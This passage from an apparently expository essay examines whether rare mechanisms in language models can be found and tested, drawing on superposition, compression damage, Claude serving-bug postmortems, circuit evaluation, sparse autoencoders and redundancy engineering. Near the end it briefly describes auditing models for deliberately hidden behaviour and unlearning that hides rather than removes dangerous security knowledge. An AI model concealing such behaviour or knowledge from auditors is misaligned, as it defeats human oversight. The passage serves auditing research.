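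Features can also share neurons through superposition. Linda found that giving the features random directions and the same output strength does slightly worse than dropping features or having them share single neurons. The best arrangements of three features in two neurons and of four features in three neurons do exactly as well as those two methods. According to the post, this tie should hold in general, but it doesn't include a proof.

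For one active feature at a time, a short argument does prove it. List the network's outputs for all *T* inputs in a square table, which should have 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Because everything passes through *D* neurons, the table can have rank at most *D*. For any arrangement that uses all the neurons, the best possible weighted sums turn the table into a projection Π onto a *D*-dimensional space, and the total squared error is

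$$\sum_{j=1}^{T} (1 - \Pi_{jj}) = T - D$$

Dividing by *T* gives 1 − *D*/*T* again. The error on feature *j* is 1 − Π*ⱼⱼ*, and these errors can take any values from 0 to 1 that add up to *T* − *D*. So in this network the number of neurons alone determines the best average squared error, and the average doesn't show which features work.

### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained networks on a harder version of this problem. Each network has 100 inputs and one layer of 50 neurons. Each input is zero 98 percent of the time and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. For each input, the network should output the same number if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This function is called a ReLU. Each neuron can compute one ReLU, so the network has to compute twice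 as many as it has neurons.

Several inputs can now be active at once, so the exact tie may not hold. A network trained on squared error learned only half of the 100 functions, while one trained on the fourth power of the error computed all of them about equally well.

For each network, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the 100 functions' errors by their mean to get the coefficient of variation. If half the errors are zero and the other half are equal, the coefficient is 1. With squared error it was 0.999. With exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 it was between 0.028 and 0.046, so the fourth power isn't the only one that spreads the error almost evenly.

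The network trained on fourth-power loss gives each function its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 functions. The combinations overlap, so an active function interferes with the outputs of others. The network limits this interference by making all its outputs slightly too small. Ignoring half the functions would produce about 28 times as much fourth-power loss as this arrangement does.

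The comparison of errors across functions counts a function's error only when its input is positive. It shows that every function works in that case, but leaves out the small false outputs that functions produce when their inputs are not positive.

### Training against attacks

Developers who worry about worst cases often use adversarial training, which adds examples altered to make the network fail, but this can lead a network to drop weak mechanisms. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and recover them, using squared error. In adversarial training, half of the loss came from inputs altered to increase the error. At all four levels of sparsity tested, the network with adversarial training dropped more features than the one with ordinary training.

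In a second experiment, Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 to make them strong and the values of 70 others by 0.2 to make them weak. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity. At the two highest levels, ordinary training dropped none.

The clean split is partly due to the design. The attacks could move an input by a distance of roughly 1, while a weak feature's value never exceeded 0.2, so an attack could overwhelm any weak feature. Elimadi also chose the four levels from a range where adversarial training consistently dropped more features. The dropped features were weak but no rarer than the others. Still, the experiment shows that defending against the worst small change to an input is different from making every mechanism work, and can even prevent it.

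### How far the toy results carry over

The exact tie depends on the outputs being plain weighted sums. The networks of Elhage and colleagues, like Elimadi's, also replace negative outputs with zero. If three features share two neurons, with their directions 120 degrees apart, then when one feature is active at full strength, the other two outputs are −1/2. Replacing those with zero removes the interference, so the squared loss falls from 1/3 to 0. Squared error can therefore produce superposition in a network that can remove the interference.

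The tie also assumes that all features are equally common, which in real use they aren't. If two features with frequencies *p*₁ and *p*₂ share a neuron, and *p*₁ is the larger, the best squared losses are

$$\text{sharing: } \frac{2\,p_1 p_2}{p_1+p_2} \qquad\qquad \text{dropping the rarer feature: } p_2$$

Sharing is worse than dropping the rarer feature whenever the two features' frequencies differ. If one feature is active on 9 percent of inputs and the other on 1 percent, sharing gives an error of 0.018 and dropping gives 0.010. With many features, the argument about the table's rank shows that no arrangement of weighted sums beats keeping the *D* most common features and dropping the rest. This strong bias against rare features doesn't appear when all frequencies are equal.

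The fourth power reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Sharing one neuron between two features works better than dropping the rarer one, unless the other is more than about 57 times as common. A network can also give the rare feature a weaker signal instead of dropping it, but if the other feature is 10,000 times as common, the best signal for the rare one is about a hundredth of full strength.

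Language models mostly train on a different penalty, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. It grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so neglecting a possible token can raise the penalty more than it would under squared error. In Linda's smallest networks, cross-entropy produced superposition most consistently. But training still averages the penalty over the text. If a token is correct one time in a million and the model gives it a probability of one in a million, the penalty is 13.8 each time it is correct but adds only 0.000014 to the average.

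A network also need not drop features if it has room for all of them. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2026) studied a linear model with a separate weight for each feature and far more weights than training examples. It proved that, when trained on squared error, the model can learn many features that each appear in only one example. If the model has learned the common features from other examples and a new example contains one rare feature, subtracting the common features' contribution from the answer leaves the rare feature's contribution. The proof of exact recovery assumes that the training answers contain no noise. With noise, the error in that single answer is added directly to the estimate of the rare feature's contribution.

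Zhou and colleagues found similar behaviour in networks that add three pictured digits and process each picture separately. Networks that processed all three pictures as one input did much worse, as did those with a strong penalty on large weights. Rare mechanisms therefore depend on the network's design and training settings as well as on the loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether their results extend to networks with several layers.

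### What compression damages

Researchers can damage a working model and see whether its abilities decline together, although nobody can list the features that a large model dropped during training. Developers routinely do this kind of damage to make models cheaper to run. Pruning sets some weights to zero, and quantisation stores the weights with less precision.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, studied networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They trained 30 networks for each level of pruning and counted the classes whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average:

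| Compression | Average accuracy (%) | Classes affected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68 | – |
| 30 percent of weights removed | 76.46 | 68 |
| 50 percent removed | 75.87 | 170 |
| 70 percent removed | 75.02 | 372 |
| 90 percent removed | 72.60 | 637 |
| 8-bit fixed-point weights | 76.46 | 119 |

The test would flag about 50 of the 1,000 classes by chance, so the 68 flagged at the lightest level are weak evidence. The 170 flagged at the next level are much stronger evidence, and the average had fallen by less than one point at that level. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the classes that fell relative to it lost much more than the others gained.

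Hooker and colleagues concluded that quantisation does less uneven damage than pruning, but they compared it with pruning that removed 90 percent of the weights. When both methods had the same average accuracy, 76.46 percent, quantisation affected more classes than pruning.

They also looked for images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from the original networks'. Many were unusual or difficult, and the original networks got only about 40 percent of them right. But some had no clear right answer. People judged that 20 percent of these images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9 percent of other images, and that 59 percent showed several objects, compared with 40 percent.

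Recent studies find the same unevenness in language models. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, applied seven kinds of damage to eight models and tested them on 16 tasks. Four kinds were random, such as adding noise to the weights, and three were compression methods that developers use. They describe the share of an ability that survives as

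$$\text{share left} = e^{-n h}$$

where *h* is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task, and *n* is the fragility of the task. If some damage leaves 80 percent of an ability with a fragility of 1, it leaves 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, of an ability with a fragility of 4.

Wang and Bagci could then test directly whether damage spreads evenly. They estimated a compression's strength from four tasks and used it to predict accuracy on the other twelve. When they assumed that every ability lost the same share, their predictions were typically off by 20 to 21 percentage points. Using fragilities measured under random damage cut the error to between 11 and 12 points. That narrowly missed their target of 10, but two runs of the same random damage differed by about 12.

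Random damage destroyed abilities in nearly the same order as compression did, so the order can't mainly be due to how compression methods select which weights to remove. These methods often select weights by their effect on sample text, which could put abilities that are rare in that text at greater risk. Tasks failed earlier when the undamaged model had scored the right answer only slightly above the best wrong one. Abilities also failed earlier when the model had to write an answer in a fixed template than when it could choose from a list.

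Rarity mattered too, though less. Among questions the undamaged model got right, damage tended to destroy facts with rare answers first. Between the top and bottom quarters of each scale, the share of ability left differed by 17 points for the familiarity of the answer, 33 for the task and 42 for the answer format. These results apply to short answers, and the order was less stable in longer tasks such as writing code.

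*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the finding on rarity. The researchers tested 11 compression methods on three models and found that heavier compression often reduced accuracy by a larger proportion on questions about well-known subjects than on questions about obscure ones. For example, a fall from 50 to 40 percent would be a larger proportional loss than a fall from 20 to 17 percent. Accuracy was still higher on well-known subjects unless compression had ruined the model.

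The two studies also measured different kinds of rarity. Wu and colleagues grouped questions by how well known their subject was, while Wang and Bagci counted how often the answer appears in a large collection of text. An obscure person may have a common occupation, so a question about a rare subject can have a familiar answer. For capital cities, the capital's frequency predicted which facts survived, even among countries mentioned equally often, but the country's frequency did not. This difference in measurement is a plausible explanation for the disagreement, although the studies also used different questions.

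An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues found that a model's overall score for social bias could stay stable while its bias rose for some groups and fell for others. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of small, heavily quantised models, therefore compares each word with itself before and after compression. It reports that these models still write rare words that they can no longer define.

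The choice of test can also hide losses. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that pruned models often pick the right answer from a list after losing the ability to produce it. A multiple-choice score can therefore stay high while the model fails users who ask the same questions without listing options.

Some models contain subnetworks called "experts" and use only a few of them to process each token. *Mosaic Pruning* (2025) cut such a model from eight experts per layer to four. Its method kept a range of specialized experts and did about 9 percent better on four tests of mathematics and coding than another method that kept mostly general-purpose ones.

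These experiments show that damage to a trained model has uneven effects, but not how many of its mechanisms were already broken. Wang and Bagci's list of fragile facts leaves out any fact that the model got wrong before it was damaged, because the model had no correct answer to lose.

### Three faults in serving Claude

A fault can also lie in the system that runs a model. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three such faults that made Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025.

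The first fault began on August 5 and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made it much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Later messages in the same conversation were likely to go to the same server, so the fault hit some users repeatedly. On Amazon's service, the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected peaked at 0.18 percent, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004 percent.

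The second fault began on August 25, when a wrong setting on some servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Users saw Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious mistakes in code. The fault affected two Opus models for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week.

The third fault involved a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens. It was supposed to risk mistakes only among the least probable ones, but a compiler bug sometimes made it drop the most probable token. An earlier workaround hid the problem until Anthropic removed that workaround in late August. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company's account gives dates and models for the second and third faults, but not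 the share of requests affected.

Anthropic says its evaluations weren't sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public notice of the incident, credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the bugs.

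A benchmark could easily miss the first fault. Suppose a model normally solves 80 percent of 500 test tasks. Chance would typically move its score by about 1.8 points. If 0.8 percent of requests went to the wrong server and all of them failed, the score would drop by only 0.64 points. If 16 percent went to the wrong server and it spoiled one in ten of the answers that would have been right, the score would still drop by only 1.3 points. Tests run on servers without the fault would show no drop.

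Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations, which it planned to run continuously on the servers that customers use, and added a check for unexpected characters. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who objected to the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. He thought the company was relying too much on better evaluations. This argument for testing each component is strong for the third fault, because a test could compare the shortcut's result with an exact calculation.

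But component tests can miss the condition that triggers a fault. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three more problems. One was a change that was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews, unit tests and tests of the complete product all missed the bug, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle.

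Another problem was an instruction limiting the length of Claude's messages. It passed several weeks of internal tests before release. Engineers later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3 percent drop.

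## Can the components be identified well enough to test?

Anthropic's engineers could remove lines from Claude's instructions one at a time because they had a complete list of the lines. The entries in a chip's lookup table and a model's vocabulary are also fully listed. For the rest of a language model, researchers have to work out what the components are before they can report an error rate for each one. If their list leaves out a mechanism, nobody will write a test for it. If one entry covers two mechanisms, it can pass its test because the common mechanism works, even if the rare one is broken.

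### Three circuits and a million pairs of prompts

Much of the work on finding components is about circuits, the subsets of components that carry out one task. Researchers usually check a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how closely the output matches the full model's, averaged over many prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) instead looked for the prompts on which three published circuits did worst.

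The first circuit completes sentences such as "Afterwards, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a necklace to", where the next word should be "Mary". The second completes prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17", which should continue with a number above 41. Both circuits are in GPT-2 small. The third is in a four-layer model and predicts which parameter comes next in the documentation of a Python function.

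To switch off the parts outside a circuit, the researchers ran the model on a second prompt for the same task and copied those parts' values from that run. They combined 1,000 real prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts, which gave a million pairs for each task. For each pair they calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D = \sum_t M(t)\,\ln\frac{M(t)}{C(t)}$$

where *M*(*t*) is the probability that the full model gives to token *t* and *C*(*t*) is the probability that the circuit gives it. The divergence is 0 when the two agree exactly. If the model is certain of one word, a divergence of 5 means that the circuit gives that word a probability of only 0.7 percent.

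| Task | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the name | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Naming the parameter | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Choosing a later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

On the name task, many of the worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit are dormant in ordinary sentences and become active when the object is romantic. This is still a hypothesis, because they didn't identify those components. If it is right, a tester working from the published circuit would never test them. The prompts used only eight objects, and others might activate more components.

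Seven of the ten worst pairs on the parameter task had the same replacement prompt, a function with a parameter called "file". In those pairs, the circuit predicted "file", although the word appeared nowhere in the real prompt. The word could only have come through parts of the model that the circuit leaves out. The year circuit's most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

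These circuits also did badly on average, which makes the results harder to interpret as rare failures. On the name task, the worst pair was 5.6 standard deviations above the mean. The largest of a million independent draws from a normal distribution would typically be about 4.9 above it, so the tail is only a little heavier than normal. The mean was high partly because the test was stricter than the usual one. In the original data, a replacement prompt for the name task differed from the real one only in its names, while here the object and the place could differ too.

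How many pairs does a tester need before trusting such figures? Suppose she draws *n* independent pairs and takes the *k*th smallest divergence. This is at least as large as the true *p*th percentile whenever fewer than *k* of her pairs fall below that percentile, which happens with probability

$$P\big(\text{Binomial}(n, p) \le k-1\big)$$

For example, the sixth-largest of 1,049 divergences is an upper limit on the 99th percentile with 95 percent confidence. An upper limit on the 99.9th percentile with 99.9 percent confidence requires 31,236 pairs. The million pairs in the study reused the same 2,000 prompts, so they count as only about 1,000. But a limit on the 99.9th percentile doesn't cover the worst 0.1 percent of pairs, and a component that one prompt in 100,000 needs could fail every time with all of its failures in that group.

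### Circuits that change with the prompt

Automatic methods for finding circuits can miss a rare mechanism, just as an average score can. They usually measure how much each connection between components affects the output on each prompt, average over the prompts, and keep the connections with the largest averages. A connection that changes the output by 0.5 on one prompt in 1,000 has an average effect of 0.0005, so it ranks below a connection that changes every output by 0.001.

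The choice of prompts therefore affects which circuit a researcher finds. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, and the groups shared almost no connections. Since people can phrase a task in countless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for it. A better scoring method made circuits more stable when the researchers drew new prompts from the same templates, but could not remove the differences between templates.

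However, two circuits can look different and do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must continue with D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using groups of tokens that were rare, common or in between in the training text. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and had different connections. Yet circuits found with one group of tokens also worked on the others. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in most groups' circuits recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

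Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran their tests on small models they had trained to use two separate rules, and the tests did detect the difference. So the lack of overlap between Wu and colleagues' two groups is not enough to prove that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for verbs. Each group's circuits would also have to fail on the other group's prompts.

Rare tokens don't necessarily need their own components, at least for copying, which may make the components easier to list. But two careful researchers could still produce different lists for the same task. How they test a list also affects how accurate it appears. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, and this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the connections that the method had selected.

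Wu and colleagues defend circuits against one charge. A common score compares how much the output changes in the circuit and in the full model when the prompt changes:

$$\text{unfaithfulness} = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{change in the circuit}}{\text{change in the model}}\,\right|$$

Suppose the circuit's change is too large by 0.04. If the model's change is 0.50, the score is an acceptable 0.08, but if the model's change is 0.01, the score is 4. They argue that most of the extremely bad scores on single prompts come from small denominators like this rather than from serious faults in the circuit. The argument doesn't explain the failures on kisses and necklaces, because uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used KL divergence, which doesn't divide by the model's change.

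A convincing list of components may not describe anything the network has learned. In 2009, neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in a brain scanner and found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions, because their analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons it made. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper proposes treating each explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. Without such a check, a tester might measure error rates for components that don't exist.

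### Splitting the weights into pieces

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* suggested using worst cases to find better components, as well as to criticise the ones already found. Two years later, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition. It works on a model's weights instead of its activations:

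1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, plus a small remainder. A rank-one piece responds to one pattern in its input and adds one fixed pattern to its output, in proportion to the strength of the response.
2. Train a second network to give each piece a causal importance *g*, from 0 to 1, at every position in a text. A value of 1 means that the model needs the piece there, and 0 means that removing it should make no difference.
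3. Multiply each piece by a mask *m*, which can take any value from *g* to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays fully on. A piece with an importance of 0 can be on, off or anywhere in between.
4. Choose some masks at random. Choose others adversarially, by adjusting them step by step in whatever direction moves the output furthest from the original model's.
5. Train the pieces and their importances so that the output stays close to the original under both kinds of mask. At the same time, penalise the number of pieces that are important at each position, and penalise pieces that are important at many positions.

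Leaving aside the remainder, the altered matrix is

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

where $v_c$ is the pattern that piece *c* responds to and $u_c$ is the pattern it adds.

A simple test that switches off all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once can miss pieces whose effects cancel. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5. Switching both off changes nothing, so the simple test would classify both as unimportant. But switching off either one alone would change the output, so the stricter test has to count both as important.

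Braun and colleagues give another reason. A decomposition could contain a separate piece for every training text, each built to reproduce the right output for that text alone. With every other piece off, this would match the model perfectly, but it would be a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. When the masks leave some of the other pieces partly on, those pieces interfere with the output and reveal the problem.

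The researchers applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 pieces available, 9,972 were live, and the model used an average of about 205 at each position. The number of live pieces hardly changed when the researchers made half as many pieces available, or up to four times as many.

A piece counted as live if its average causal importance was above one in a million. A piece that the model needed at fewer than one position in a million would count as dead, so a tester checking the live pieces would skip it. The decomposition was also incomplete on average. Keeping only the pieces with some importance at each position raised the mean loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a loss the original model had reached after 11.8 percent of its training compute.

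The adversarial masks did much more damage. The divergence from the original model was 0.83 with 20 steps of search, 1.35 with 40, 3.84 with 80, 25.3 with 160 and 40.2 with 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces can therefore change the output completely, and a short search doesn't find the worst of them.

### Six pieces that seem to explain a pronoun

In one example, "The princess lost her crown," the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Braun and colleagues looked for the smallest set of pieces that would predict "her" with everything else off, and found a set of six. Four carry the fact that the princess is female forward to the next word. The other two respond to "lost" and raise the score of pronouns.

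They then searched again, this time requiring the prediction to survive random and adversarial masks. That search kept 150 pieces:

| Setting of the other pieces | Probability of "her" with 6 pieces kept | With 150 pieces kept |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six-piece circuit is easy to understand, and it also works when "lady" replaces "princess". But its score of 0.895 is well above the full model's 0.586, which is a warning sign. A researcher who stopped at the high score would have missed that the circuit leaves out the full model's pieces that favour other words and the pieces that hold those back.

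A second example doesn't depend on an adversary that sets thousands of masks. Given "< u , v", the model predicts a closing bracket with a probability of 0.547. A 14-piece circuit predicts it almost perfectly with everything else off. Under ordinary masking, removing the output pieces of the second attention layer from the larger, 158-piece circuit also leaves the probability at about 1.000, so those pieces look unnecessary. But removing them from the original model lowered the probability from 0.547 to 0.015. An ablation test that keeps only a small circuit can therefore give the wrong answer about whether the model needs a component.

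### How much robustness to demand

Braun and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every possible adversarial mask, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference from components that play no real part in the answer.

Suppose that 1,000 unused pieces each shift the right word's score slightly, half of them by +0.01 and half by −0.01. With all of them on, the shifts cancel. With random masks, the total shift is typically about 0.09, which hardly matters. But an adversary can switch off the 500 pieces that raise the score and leave the others on. The score then drops by 5, and the odds of the right word fall by a factor of about 150. A method that required the score to withstand this would have to count all 1,000 pieces as important, so it could no longer produce a short list.

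As a practical standard, Braun and colleagues suggest that the decomposition should withstand the ablations someone is likely to perform, on the inputs that person cares about. They add that a failure may do limited harm if it affects only a few inputs. This is sensible for editing a model, but someone testing rare mechanisms cares about exactly those few inputs, so for testing, the standard has the same weakness as an average score. The tester would do better to choose the inputs first, including rare ones, and require the decomposition to hold on each kind separately. Braun and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

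### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Sparse autoencoders are a more common way to list components, and they have been used on much larger models. They rebuild a model's activations from a dictionary of features, but never exactly. Any part of the activations they fail to rebuild is missing from the dictionary, so testing every feature would still leave that part untested.

A larger dictionary explains only some of what a smaller one misses. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) measured how much of the activations in one layer of Gemma 2 9B stayed unexplained with dictionaries of up to about a million features. If the trend continued, 18.6 percent of the variation would stay unexplained however large the dictionary. The larger autoencoders also mostly had high error on the same passages as the smaller ones.

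A simple linear function of the activations predicted about half of the error, which suggests that this half contains features the autoencoder could have learned but didn't. New autoencoders trained on the rest reconstructed it poorly and found features that were harder to interpret. The rest may not be a sum of separate features, in which case no autoencoder of this kind will represent it properly.

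Autoencoders are more likely to miss rare features. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work showing that how often a city, animal or chemical element occurs predicts whether an autoencoder learns a feature for it.

An autoencoder can also learn the right feature but fail to activate it on particular words. David Chanin and colleagues described this problem, called feature absorption, in 2024. In one of their examples, a feature seemed to mark words that begin with S, but it did not activate on "short". Another feature, specific to "short", represented the first-letter information instead.

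Training rewards this. Let *s* be the direction for "begins with S" and *t* the direction for everything else about "short", each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. The autoencoder can rebuild *s* + *t* with two active features, each at strength 1, or with one feature that points along *s* + *t*, at strength √2 (about 1.41). Both rebuild the activation perfectly, but the second uses fewer active features and a lower total strength. Training penalizes one or the other of these quantities, so autoencoders tend to learn the single feature.

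A report on each feature would then list "short" as a missed activation, even though the language model may correctly represent that the word begins with S. A tester who chooses only texts on which the S feature is active could also miss a real fault on "short", because that selection would never include the word.

It is also hard to check what a rare feature means. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, on about one token in 10,000. A random sample of text may well contain neither, and nobody can test an explanation of the feature without an example of text it responds to.

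Common features have problems too. Across hundreds of autoencoders, the features that contributed most to total activation were the least interpretable and the most likely to duplicate one another, so Zhang and Wang want evaluations to give them more weight. That makes sense for someone tracing how a model usually works, but it would make a fault in a rare feature even harder to see in the overall score.

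### Single neurons

Neurons avoid the problem of missing entries because a model's designers fix the number of neurons, and together the neurons account exactly for the output of their layers. Researchers moved away from them because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In late 2026, several groups argued that this view had been too pessimistic.

Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures could be explained by how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on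 how many weak activations one counts.

That warning matters more for rare mechanisms than for the general claim. In a model with a million neurons, 2 to 4 percent of the poles would be 40,000 to 80,000 parts that nobody understands. A rarely used mechanism could also be in the small offshoots of a neuron's main job, which a single label for the neuron would not cover.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates a neuron in published models and what it adds to the model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. It also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved its output to most other layers.

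A neuron with a single output can have more than one use. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and also when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically written description of what activates this neuron, from an earlier study, didn't mention "John". A tester would need to try both uses, since the parts of the model that recognise the program could fail while those that recognise the Gospel still work.

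Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent related concepts. The component that carries a fact may therefore be a group of neurons, and switching them off one at a time could make each look unnecessary.

Tigges and colleagues come closest to a testable list of components. They sort each neuron's activations into modes, according to which other parts of the network drive the neuron and use its output, and have AI agents describe what the neuron does. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would help a tester who can't find natural examples.

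Most neurons had a single mode or one that greatly outweighed the others. But 95 percent accuracy against random text is an average over activations, and a description can reach it without covering the rare modes. The Good–Turing method could at least estimate what share of a neuron's activations belongs to unlisted modes.

Neurons are also only part of a language model. Its attention layers, which move information between words, have no neurons of this kind. Their natural units are heads, but Braun and colleagues found that several heads can share a single job. In one layer, a pair of pieces made most of the heads attend to recent words, and removing the pair's contribution affected all of those heads. Testing one head at a time could miss a fault in that pair.

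A tester doesn't always need a complete list of components, because comparing two versions of a model can show where to look. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of models before and after extra training, which helped an auditor find deliberately hidden behaviour. They also examined models trained to forget dangerous knowledge about computer security. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model whose knowledge is only hidden does badly on questions about the subject, although the mechanism that holds the answers is still there.

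## Do components fail separately or together?

Suppose a tester has measured how often each of a system's components fails. To work out how often the whole system fails, the tester also needs to know whether the components fail on the same inputs.

Take 10,000 components that each fail on one input in a million. The chance that at least one of them fails on a given input can't exceed the sum of the separate chances:

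$$P(\text{at least one fails}) \le \sum_i p_i = 10{,}000 \times 10^{-6} = 1\%$$

This is called the union bound. It holds however the failures are related, which is why the earlier testing budgets could rely on it, but it can be much higher than the true chance. If the components fail independently, the true chance is 0.995 percent. If they all fail on the same inputs, the true chance is one in a million, which is 10,000 times lower than the bound.

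A failure that needs several things to go wrong at once, as in ARC's example of three rare conditions, is more likely if those things tend to happen together. If a component and its backup each fail with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is *p*² if they are independent, but *p* if they always fail together. A tester can safely add measured error rates, but can multiply them only with evidence of independence. Testing each component by itself doesn't provide that evidence.

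### Shared causes

Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, a university lecture, covers several ways to allow for common-cause failures like the one suspected in the Pentium's table. The simplest is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a share β of each component's failures come from a cause that disables every copy at once. If each of two components fails with probability *q*, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \big((1-\beta)\,q\big)^2 + \beta q$$

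Engineers can estimate β from the records of American nuclear plants. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for pairs of motor-driven pumps, both pumps failed in 1.07 percent of the events in which at least one failed to start. Each of those double failures counts as two pump failures, so β is about 2.1 percent.

Suppose each pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the pumps were independent, both would fail once in a million attempts. With β at 2.1 percent, both fail about once in 45,000, or 22 times as often. Shared causes account for nearly all of these double failures. If engineers made each pump ten times as reliable without changing β, the pair would become about ten times as reliable, rather than the hundred times expected if the pumps were independent. A third identical pump would hardly help,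 because the model assumes that a shared cause disables all three.

The share also depends on the cause. For these pumps, it was 1.5 percent of events caused by design or construction errors and 3.5 percent of events caused by something in the environment, such as debris. Ma and colleagues also report that common-cause events of all kinds fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020. This decline is good, but it leaves engineers with less data for estimating β.

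If a backup runs the same program as the primary, β is 1 for faults in that program. Two faulty Pentiums would return the same wrong quotient. Engineers therefore proposed N-version programming, in which several programmers each write a program from the same specification and the result is chosen by a vote among the programs' outputs.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The case for N-version programming depends on separately written programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own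 set of 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

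One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million cases, and one California program also failed on all 323, so the overlap wasn't due to students at one university having had the same teachers. If the two programs had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same case.

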